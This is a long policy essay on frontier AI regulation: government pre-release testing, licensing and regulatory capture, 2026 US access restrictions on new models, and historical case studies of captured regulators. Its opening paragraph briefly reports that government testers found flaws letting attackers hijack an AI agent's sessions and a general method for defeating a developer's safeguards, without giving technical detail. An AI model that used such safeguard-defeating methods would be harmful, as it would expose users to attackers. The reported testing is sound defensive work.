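Developers have changed their products after government tests. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another technique, the flaws could have let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that government testers had found a general method for defeating its safeguards, and that it had redesigned the safeguards in response.

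These are real improvements in safety, and the developers wanted them. A company loses customers if attackers can hijack its product, so its interests align with the public's. Those interests could conflict if a fault would take six months to fix while a rival was about to release a competing model. In that case, neither institute could make the developer delay its release until the fault was fixed.

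### The case for voluntary access

Supporters of voluntary testing can argue that these discoveries depended on trust. OpenAI and Anthropic gave testers internal details and prototypes of their safeguards, and their engineers worked with the testers to reproduce faults. A company under investigation might let its lawyers handle every question. It would hand over the documents the law required, but its engineers would have little reason to mention a weakness nobody had asked about.

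Voluntary testing also started sooner. The American and British institutes were testing leading models in 2024, two years before the European Commission could use its enforcement powers over such models. Institutes and developers can revise an agreement as quickly as the technology changes, whereas a legislature may take years to update a list of the access developers must provide.

The Kimi K3 report offers some support for this view. The institutes lacked their usual access to the model, so they ran fewer tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability had a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. When American developers cooperated, the institutes could switch off safeguards and use a broader set of tasks. But Kimi K3 had been out for only a week when the report appeared, so the difference is partly due to the short time available for testing.

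The argument is weaker when used against legal powers. A law could require developers to provide a version without safeguards, and the EU's powers already extend to source code. A power to compel access would not stop engineers from cooperating willingly. A developer might even be more forthcoming if it knew the institute could demand the model anyway, because refusing would gain it little.

Nobody can count what voluntary testing has missed, either. If a developer withholds its most worrying model, or gives testers too little time to find a fault, the missed problem won't appear in any report. The British institute, UK AISI, could plan to test Kimi K3 whenever Moonshot released the weights, without asking the company. It can't test the unreleased models that American developers use internally unless those developers invite it to.

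## How exposed licensing of frontier models is

Voluntary testers can find a dangerous fault in a model, but they can't stop the developer from releasing it. Under a licensing system, the developer needs official permission before release. That could prevent serious harm, but it also gives developers a much stronger reason to influence the officials who decide.

### What a licence puts at stake

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would allow wide release once the developer had shown that it met safety standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. A development licence would come earlier and could require secure storage and a risk assessment before training. The earlier licence would help because thieves can steal a model before its release, and developers may use it internally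 or never release it.

Under an ordinary safety law, a developer can sell a model unless a regulator intervenes, whereas licensing keeps the model off the market until a regulator approves it. A slow licensing official can therefore hurt a developer as much as a hostile one.

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, or about $1 billion a week, expects a new model to raise its sales by a fifth. Each week of delay then costs it $200 million. An official could save the company that amount by reviewing its application a week sooner, without approving anything unsafe. If half of the lost sales would go to a rival, the rival gains $100 million from each week of delay. One developer may therefore ask the official for a faster review while another asks for more tests. Licensing can also keep rivals out for a long time, as it did under the Civil Aeronautics Board.

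### Who can afford to comply

Much of the cost of a licence is fixed, because a small developer needs roughly the same security checks, tests and lawyers as a large one. If these cost $10 million a year, the burden is much heavier for a small company.

| Annual revenue | $10 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.02% |
| $500 million | 2% |
| $20 million | 50% |

These percentages overstate the barrier for a company training a frontier model from scratch. A company with $20 million in revenue would have to raise the money for training from investors, and a $10 million licence would add only 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run. The burden is much heavier for a small company that spends $1 million adapting an existing model and then needs the same licence to release it.

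Delay can do more damage than the direct cost of licensing. A start-up with enough cash for 12 months would use up half of it during a six-month review, while an established developer could keep selling its previous model.

Thresholds are the usual way to address this. The $500 million revenue thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would exempt the company with $20 million from the main duties. Legislators also use computing power to decide which models to cover. Anderljung and colleagues suggest computing power as an initial way to identify the most advanced models, but warn that better data and methods can also improve a model.

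Those improvements make a fixed computing threshold less useful over time. Suppose they cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. A dangerous model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. The regulator would have to lower the threshold to keep covering such models, and would then start to cover smaller companies too.

A revenue threshold doesn't have this problem, but it exempts a well-funded laboratory that has trained a powerful model and not yet sold anything. It also creates a sudden jump in costs. A company whose revenue grew by $2 million, from $499 million to $501 million, would face a new $10 million bill.

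Copying weakens both kinds of threshold. Anderljung and colleagues report that users posted Meta's LLaMA model online within a week of its announcement in 2023, although Meta had given access only to researchers. A Stanford team then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. Later research found that such imitations fall short of the original, but a cheap copy could still keep some dangerous abilities.

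Companies can also lobby to raise the threshold, which would weaken oversight, or to lower it, which could burden small rivals. An established developer that asked to lower a revenue threshold would need to explain what danger the exempt companies posed.

### The case for licensing and the case against

The best reason for licensing is that punishment may come too late. If a model helps criminals shut down hospitals, a fine won't undo the harm, and the developer may be unable to pay for it. Anderljung and colleagues point out that governments already require permission for other dangerous activities, including air travel, power generation and drug manufacturing. They would reserve licensing for AI work that could cause large-scale harm and that other rules can't control. Writing in 2023, they thought licensing might be excessive for the models that existed then.

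The paper also warns of capture, because officials who know much less than developers may come to depend on them. It suggests independent experts, cooling-off periods, rotating staff and a wide range of interest groups in rule-making, along with subsidies for small companies. Several authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which might all have needed licences. That is a reason to read the proposal carefully, but the subsidies would help their employers' competitors.

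In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha and colleagues (2024) doubt that licensing would work. Officials have no agreed way to measure whether a general-purpose model is safe enough, and a licence could strengthen the companies that already lead the market. Lyons (2026) adds in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that a drug has fixed chemical properties, whereas a language model can respond to a nearly infinite range of requests. He thinks official approval would give people a false sense of security.

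These are good objections to a certificate that declares a model safe. They are weaker against a licence that depends on narrower facts, such as whether the developer has protected the model from theft or fixed a fault that testers found.

Lyons would rely on companies' reputations and on lawsuits. His main example is Anthropic, which announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to the model instead of releasing it to the public. That was responsible, but it doesn't show that a developer under more financial pressure would do the same.

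The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, prefers private organisations that compete to set and enforce standards. It expects developers and users to abandon an organisation whose assurances prove unreliable. Credit-rating agencies are among its examples of businesses that already provide such assurance. But before the 2008 financial crisis, those agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later failed, and the banks selling the investments paid for the ratings. A private AI assessor could have the same reason to please its customers.

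### Whether safety rules are a bid to shut out rivals

R Street also applies economist Bruce Yandle's account of "bootleggers and Baptists". The name comes from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers profited from because legal shops had to close. In R Street's analogy, AI safety campaigners are the Baptists and established developers are the bootleggers. R Street accepts that many campaigners are sincere, but argues that their public appeal makes it easier for companies to win rules that raise rivals' costs.

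The investor Marc Andreessen used the same comparison in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), casting executives who ask for regulation as bootleggers hoping for a cartel protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. That year Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and blamed it for state laws that he said harmed start-ups.

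Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among its most important customers and that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted smaller companies.

All of these critics had interests of their own. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, Meta was releasing models that anyone could download, and Sacks was a technology investor. That doesn't make them wrong. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf raises a similar worry on more general grounds in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), where he argues that AI safety rules are an attractive target for capture. His argument gives reason to expect attempts at capture, but it can't show that a particular law resulted from one.

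Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge make almost the opposite charge in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025). They argue that companies use their own safety techniques and tests to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that industry controls, which helps the companies avoid outside oversight.

The positions that companies took on actual proposals offer a way to compare these charges.

| Position | Would it burden small rivals? | Would it reduce outside oversight? |
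|---|---|---|
| OpenAI proposes federal licensing, 2023 | Possibly, depending on the threshold | No |
| Anthropic asks to narrow SB 1047, 2024 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, Google and Meta oppose SB 1047, 2024 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI seeks protection from state laws, 2025 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic supports SB 53, 2025 | Little, because the main duties spare them | No |

Most of these positions fit Yew and Judge's charge better than Andreessen's. OpenAI's offer to cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for protection from state laws fits especially well. SB 53 fits partly, because it relies on safety frameworks that developers write themselves, but it also lets the state enforce them.

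OpenAI's call for licensing is the best evidence for Andreessen's argument. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models, but that regulation should not hold back small companies and open-source projects. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. By June 2026 OpenAI was planning to push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems, according to a Politico interview quoted in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*. If OpenAI had a settled plan to use licensing against its rivals, it would probably have been more consistent.

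LeCun's concern about open models is harder to answer with a size threshold. Suppose a licence requires developers to be able to withdraw a model after release. OpenAI and Anthropic can do this with models that run on their own servers, but no company can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The rule would prevent Meta from releasing models for download and would also hurt start-ups that build on free models. It might still be justified, because a dangerous model poses a greater risk if nobody can withdraw it. It would be entry-barrier capture only if developers of closed models had worked to defeat a less restrictive rule that protected the public equally well.

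### An American licence without a licensing law

In 2026 the United States got something close to a licensing regime, even though Congress had not created one and the president said he didn't want one. Mythos's hacking ability prompted officials to prepare an executive order. Under an early draft, the government would have asked developers for up to 90 days of access to advanced models before release. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days. The final order allowed up to 30 days.

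The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, was instrumental in delaying the order and dropped his opposition after the cut to 30 days. The change is strong evidence of influence, but it would amount to capture only if 30 days is too short to protect the public, which depends on how long the tests take.

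President Trump signed the order on 2 June. The text, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners".
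3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order doesn't define a trusted partner or say when everyone else may use the model. It also states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic withdrew both models from every customer to ensure it complied. The government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards on certain hacking tasks, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's view.

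The department relied on export controls, through a confidential letter informing one company that it needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies several weaknesses in this approach. One of the rules cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, not all foreigners. The regulations treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but someone who uses Fable online sees only its answers, not its code or weights (the numbers it learned in training).

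The government could argue that foreign laboratories can use a model's answers to train a copy. But the regulations don't treat giving ordinary compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert could sometimes reconstruct its source code. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

OpenAI was the next developer to face restrictions. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. On 26 June OpenAI gave access to about 20 companies. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI also objected to the process becoming "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

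| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's method | Export-control letter | Request from the White House |
| Timing | After release | Before release |
| Effect | No access for any customer | Access for about 20 companies |
| Duration | 19 days, until 1 July | 12 days, until approval on 8 July |

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The action against Anthropic showed what could happen to a company that refused a "voluntary" request. OpenAI may have agreed with the government's concerns, but it still had to consider that threat.

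The administration finished the order's voluntary framework around the start of August. It wouldn't disclose the contents or say who had seen them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records. In September the government released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. The government later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

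### The security case

The administration has a serious reason to act quickly, because a model that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair its systems or help criminals break into them. Early access gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can use the same model. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the United States in the lead.

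The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares advanced models to lasers and sensors, which have both civilian and military uses. It says early review may help officials find vulnerabilities sooner, but a voluntary system could miss models whose developers decline to take part. Even the Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

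Some secrecy is necessary, because developers could train models to pass the NSA's test tasks if it published them. But the order requires only the tests to be classified. Officials could publish deadlines, the criteria for choosing partners and the name of the person who makes the final decision without revealing any test tasks.

Acting without Congress is faster, which matters when a dangerous model may be weeks from release, but it leaves developers with less protection. The order states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A developer can still challenge an export control, but the lawsuit may outlast the restriction, as it would have with the 19-day restriction on Anthropic.

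### Favouritism between rivals

Keeping a review framework secret can create a barrier to entry without adding any formal cost. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had read the framework in a preview that largely left out open-source developers. Companies that know the rules can prepare for them during training, while others may find a problem only when their model is ready for release.

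Discretion also makes influence more valuable. When a published standard decides the outcome, a private meeting can change little. If the meeting reduced the chance of a ten-week delay by half a percentage point, it would be worth $10 million to the developer in the earlier example, at $200 million a week. If officials could decide as they liked and the same meeting reduced the chance by five percentage points, it would be worth $100 million.

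Just Security argues that large companies may prefer such a system as long as they are confident of their access to the White House. The order directs agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. A law firm quickly advised companies to approach agencies and try to become trusted partners.

The leading companies have not always felt confident, however. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) says some in the industry long for regulation like former President Joe Biden's. *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 article from the Foundation for American Innovation, says nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to win approval. These complaints are evidence against the idea that developers designed the system for themselves.

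Political control explains some of the events better. Anthropic had been in dispute with the Defense Department since February over limits on military use of its models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June order continued the feud. Allies of the administration deny this. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) points out that the restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later showed Anthropic was not the only target, which weakens the theory.

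Officials did treat Anthropic more harshly, but its models were already in use when they learned of the problem, so they could no longer quietly ask it to limit the launch. Its models may also have been more dangerous. Outsiders can't check this, because they have neither the test results nor a standard to compare them with.

Other companies may have influenced the decision. Amazon took safety concerns about Anthropic to the treasury secretary, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Amazon develops its own AI models, so it could benefit if a competitor lost customers. But it also owns a large stake in Anthropic, and a company that finds a dangerous fault ought to report it. A genuine warning can look the same as an attempt to harm a rival unless officials follow a published procedure for receiving warnings, testing the claims and recording their reasons.

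The choice of trusted partners creates another opportunity for favouritism. A bank with early access can repair its systems before its competitors do, and a software company can start building products sooner. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples of abuse. A president could give early access to his own party's national committee but not to the other party's, or block a developer while approving a competitor in which his family has invested.

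Under licensing, political control and capture can reinforce each other. The James Madison Institute warns that when a developer needs government approval to earn revenue, the government can demand concessions, including limits on what a model says. A developer may also offer concessions or donations in exchange for approval and stricter treatment of a rival. The rival might suspect this, but if it needs permission for another model in three months, it has a strong reason not to complain.

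## Regulators that were captured and then rebuilt

Licensing of frontier AI has almost no track record, but older American regulators have one. Official inquiries and audits describe how oil companies, nuclear utilities, an aircraft manufacturer and savings banks gained influence over the agencies that supervised them. They also describe what happened after Congress or the government reformed those agencies. Two other agencies, one that investigates accidents and one that approves medicines, usually get credit for resisting industry influence.

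### Offshore oil: collecting revenue and policing safety

In 1982 the Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) to lease the seabed to oil companies, collect the government's share of their revenue and enforce safety rules. The department did so because the previous collector had lost hundreds of millions of dollars a year in unpaid royalties.

By law, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had to promote both rapid offshore oil development and safety. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded in January 2011 that combining these two jobs had made the agency more susceptible to outside pressure. Politicians wanted the lease revenue and companies wanted faster permits, so safety often came second.

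Companies also obstructed specific rules. Under several administrations, MMS tried to require documented safety management systems, but industry opposition delayed the requirement until after the disaster. MMS abandoned a plan to collect more accident data when the White House budget office accepted industry's complaints about the cost, so companies had no legal duty to report near misses. American offshore drilling had the highest reported death rate among comparable countries but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that many injuries went unreported.

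Friendship mattered too. *Island Operating Company, et. al* (Kendall, 2010), an inspector general's investigation, reports that inspectors at the MMS office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted meals, places in shooting contests and a trip to a college football game. Many inspectors and company employees had known each other since childhood, and one inspector wrote that he took gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". In 2008 an inspector carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it. Gift-taking had already fallen sharply before the disaster, after MMS fired a supervisor for it in January 2007.

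On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and began a spill of about 4.9 million barrels. The commission traced the blowout to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, including the misreading of a pressure test that had revealed a faulty seal in the well. Graham and Reilly (2011), in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*, told Congress that no regulation specified how to perform this test or what counted as a pass. Better rules might have prevented the accident, but nobody can be sure that a more independent MMS would have written them.

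The Interior Department then divided MMS into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue, finishing in October 2011. The commission wanted a safety agency with more protection, including industry funding and a head whose fixed term would span more than one presidency, but Congress never created it.

Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* argues that the split was largely symbolic, because revenue staff had always worked separately, in Colorado, and leasing and safety staff kept sharing a computer system and a New Orleans office after they joined different bureaus. It also shows that politicians of both parties had wanted more drilling. Congress held 22 hearings that dealt with offshore regulation from 1982 to 1995, but only one in the next 14 years. MMS was therefore lenient partly because it was obeying elected politicians, which is not the same as capture. The abandoned accident data are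 a better example of capture that weakens regulation, because companies asked for the change and it deprived the regulator of information about danger.

The new safety bureau was slow to improve. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), an audit for Congress, found that the bureau still used investigation procedures from before the disaster and had no clear criteria for imposing fines. It had also undone a reform that let environmental staff report directly to headquarters instead of regional managers. The bureau later wrote the missing policies, and 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle* says the auditors eventually found it had met all their criteria for restructuring. But in 2024 GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* found that the bureau rarely fined companies that missed deadlines for dismantling old wells and platforms.

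In July 2026 the Interior Department put leasing and safety back under one agency. Its *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* says the merger will remove duplicated management, while revenue collection stays separate and the safety rules adopted since 2010 remain in force. It also says that reviews blamed companies for the disaster, not the organisation of MMS, but the commission also criticised the agency's conflicting duties. If Carrigan is right about how little the split changed, the merger may make little difference to daily work, but one director will again have to choose between faster leasing and stricter safety enforcement. Senior Democrats had already asked Congress's auditors to investigate, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from Jared Huffman's office.

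### Nuclear power: separating the promoter from the regulator

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed it. Its leaders already wanted the industry to grow, so companies didn't need to win them over. In 1965 the AEC updated a study of reactor accidents, found that the damage could be much worse than it had estimated, and withheld the results until 1973. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC's narrow reading of environmental law made "a mockery of the Act". Hearings in 1972 revealed that some of the AEC's own engineers doubted that emergency cooling systems would work.

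Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. It gave nuclear research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department, and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Congress acted without a reactor disaster to force the change, because critics had lost trust in the AEC and the oil crisis had made politicians want a single agency for energy research.

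The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not have the Atomic Energy Commission's duty to promote nuclear power, but it inherited many of its staff and some of their sympathy for the industry. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, which concentrated on licensing at the expense of wider safety problems. In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's financial losses.

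Other critics of the NRC say it became too strict. It authorised no new power reactor between 1978 and 2012, although for most of that time no company applied to build one. Safety advocates quoted in *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) blame the lack of applications on cheap natural gas and a lack of finance. But the NRC may also have discouraged applications if companies expected a slow and expensive review. In 2024 Congress passed a bipartisan law to speed up licensing, and in January 2025 the NRC changed its mission statement to recognise its role in enabling nuclear technology.

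President Trump then took much tighter control of the NRC. A February 2025 order requires the White House to review the agency's significant rules before the public sees them, and the president settles any disagreement. Another order, signed on 23 May 2025, gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The next month Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner. Camacho reports that Energy Department officials joined a board steering the overhaul, and that the NRC lost more than a tenth of its staff in a year. Three current officials told him that the agency now makes major decisions only with the consent of the Energy Department or the White House.

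In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping a 50-year-old principle of minimising people's exposure to radiation, as ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) reported. An October NRC rule lets reviewers rely on earlier approvals of demonstration reactors by the Energy Department or the military. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes a November rule that limits an independent expert committee to novel or safety-significant questions.

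These changes may have benefits. The NRC (2026) points to the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades and to its fastest ever licence renewal, which took less than 12 months. A quick review can be as careful as a slow one, and experts who skip routine questions have more time for difficult ones. It will take years to judge whether safety has suffered, because serious reactor accidents are rare.

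Political control explains most of the NRC's loss of independence, because the orders came from the president. Some of those orders also frustrated the industry. NRC commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion energy in May 2025, but the White House was still reviewing it in February 2026. Capture may have contributed too. Prominent technology investors had campaigned for faster permits, and the companies developing AI want more electricity, but wanting changes doesn't show that they caused them.

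Stephen Burns, a former NRC chairman, suggested watching how the agency handles designs that the Energy Department or the military has already approved. If reviewers still find and correct faults in these designs, they would be exercising independent judgement. If they accept every design unchanged, outsiders could check whether specialists with no role in the approvals find problems the reviewers missed.

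### Aircraft: letting Boeing's employees approve its designs

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees certify parts of their own aircraft, because it can't hire enough engineers to check everything. The FAA used to choose these employees, and they reported to its engineers. Under a system the FAA approved for Boeing in 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers. By 2019, Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had about 45.

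An employee who delays a new aircraft to check a fault is doing what the government needs, but the delay costs her employer money. In a 2016 company survey cited by the House Transportation Committee, 39% of the Boeing unit members who responded said they had experienced or seen undue pressure. Boeing had a particular reason to avoid questions about pilot training for its new 737 MAX, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator.

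The MAX had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development but did not clearly explain the change to the FAA officials responsible for approving it. Pilots' manuals did not describe the software. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

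After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause up to 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying. In its 2020 report, the House committee criticised the FAA for failing to supervise Boeing properly and described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists. The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, but the Transportation Department's inspector general also found that FAA engineers had not fully understood the software before the first crash.

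In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer chooses for its certification unit. The act also makes it illegal for company managers to interfere with the unit's work and requires manufacturers to disclose important changes to safety systems. Congress still let manufacturers do certification work for the FAA, since ending this delegation would have required the agency to hire many more specialists.

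Later reviews found that the reform had helped but left some of the pressure in place. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganised unit had more independence, but that managers could still retaliate against the unit's members through decisions on pay and layoffs.

A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. That October, the Transportation Department's inspector general judged the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production ineffective. These failures show that the FAA still had trouble supervising Boeing, but they were in manufacturing, so they don't show that the new certification rules had failed. In September 2025 the FAA returned some of Boeing's power to certify finished aircraft as safe to fly, which it had withdrawn after earlier problems.

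### Savings banks: a regulator that needed to keep its customers

Congress created the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 1989 to regulate savings banks, often called thrifts, replacing a regulator discredited by a wave of thrift failures. The OTS was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and a bank could leave by changing its charter, the legal form that determines which agency supervises it. A strict decision could therefore cost the OTS income, while a reputation for leniency could attract new banks. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, switched to the OTS from another federal regulator in March 2007.

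Washington Mutual, the largest thrift, supplied 12% to 15% of the revenue of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). A Senate subcommittee under Carl Levin and Tom Coburn reported in 2011 that OTS examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years. Senior OTS officials relied on the bank's promises to fix them and took little formal action. The OTS director called Washington Mutual "my largest constituent" in an email. The bank failed in September 2008 with about $300 billion in assets, the largest bank failure in American history.

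The OTS also helped at least one bank hide its condition. In May 2008 a senior official let IndyMac, a large mortgage lender, record an $18 million payment as though it had arrived before the end of March. The Treasury's inspector general found that this made the bank appear well capitalised when it was not. IndyMac failed two months later.

The fear of losing fees was probably not the only cause. Examiners at other agencies, whose banks had less freedom to leave, also underestimated the danger of mortgage lending. Many people believed that house prices would keep rising and that financial companies could manage their own risks, and the OTS had more reason than most regulators to accept these beliefs.

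A 2010 law abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, and other banking agencies took over its work the next year. The law also limits banks' ability to change charters to escape enforcement. But a healthy bank can still choose between a state and a federal charter, and the main federal regulator of national banks still depends on fees from them.

A bank's choice of regulator still matters. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied state-chartered banks that federal and state examiners take turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded the banks' safety ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. Because both groups examined the same banks, the gap doesn't come from riskier banks choosing lenient supervisors. State examiners seemed to be lenient out of concern for the local economy and, to some extent, because they lacked resources.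 The researchers found no support for the idea that examiners were seeking jobs in industry, so leniency isn't necessarily a sign of corruption.

### Two agencies with a reputation for resistance

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it doesn't write rules, issue licences or collect fees from airlines. It has been fully independent of the Transportation Department since 1975. A manufacturer can't get faster approval by pleasing an investigator. The board also has no certification decisions to defend, so it can criticise the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) more freely. In 2025 it found that weak FAA oversight had contributed to a blowout on a 737 MAX.

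This independence comes with less power. The NTSB began recommending automatic systems to stop train collisions around 1970, but Congress did not require them on major routes until 2008, after a crash near Los Angeles killed 25 people. Industry can also still influence the board, which lets manufacturers and airlines take part in investigations because it needs their technical knowledge. In a 1999 study, the research institute RAND warned that this could create conflicts of interest when companies faced large lawsuits. Independence from industry also does not prevent political control. President Trump removed the board's vice-chairman in May 2025.

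The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medicine off the market, so companies have much to gain from influencing it. In September 1960, Merrell asked it to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Germany. Approval was then automatic after 60 days unless the FDA found the application incomplete. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of safety, although Merrell contacted her and her superiors about 50 times. The company withdrew its application in March 1962, after doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects. That October, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

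In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA's reputation helped it resist pressure for decades. Doctors, scientists and the public trusted the agency, so a company that attacked it risked looking reckless. FDA officials' standing among other scientists also depended on the agency's reputation, so even officials who cared about industry's interests had something to lose if they approved a dangerous drug.

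The FDA had not always deserved that trust. Henry Welch, who ran its antibiotics division, resigned in 1960 after a Senate investigation revealed that he had earned about $287,000 from journals that depended on drug companies' money. Kelsey and Welch worked for the same agency under the same law, so the agency's legal powers can't explain why they behaved differently. Kelsey's success also depended on her superiors not overruling her.

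A strong reputation can make officials too cautious. The harm from a dangerous drug that the FDA approved is easy to see, but patients who die waiting for a useful drug seldom know that earlier approval might have saved them. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them noticeably more effective. New drugs were becoming scarcer in other countries too, so the law may not account for the whole drop. Since 1992 the FDA has also collected fees from companies seeking approval, which complicates any account of how it protects its independence.

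### Why reorganisation was not enough

Each of the four failed arrangements gave officials, or company employees acting on their behalf, a reason to be lenient. The reforms usually removed only part of that reason.

| Original arrangement | What rewarded leniency | What remained after reform |
|---|---|---|
| MMS | Lease revenue and faster permits | Political demand for drilling; leasing and safety together again since 2026 |
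| AEC | Duty to promote nuclear power | Sympathy for industry, and presidential control of the NRC |
| FAA delegation | Boeing controlled the careers of people approving its designs | Boeing still employs them |
| OTS | Fees from banks that could leave | Banks' choice between state and federal charters |

These regulators often failed even though their own staff had spotted the problem. AEC engineers doubted the cooling systems, NRC staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse, FAA specialists objected to Boeing's designs and OTS examiners recorded hundreds of faults. In each case, someone more senior failed to act or overruled them. Hiring more examiners would have done little to fix this, although MMS and the FAA were also short of expertise. A reform has to change what happens after an examiner finds a problem, for instance by making managers explain in writing why they rejected the warning.

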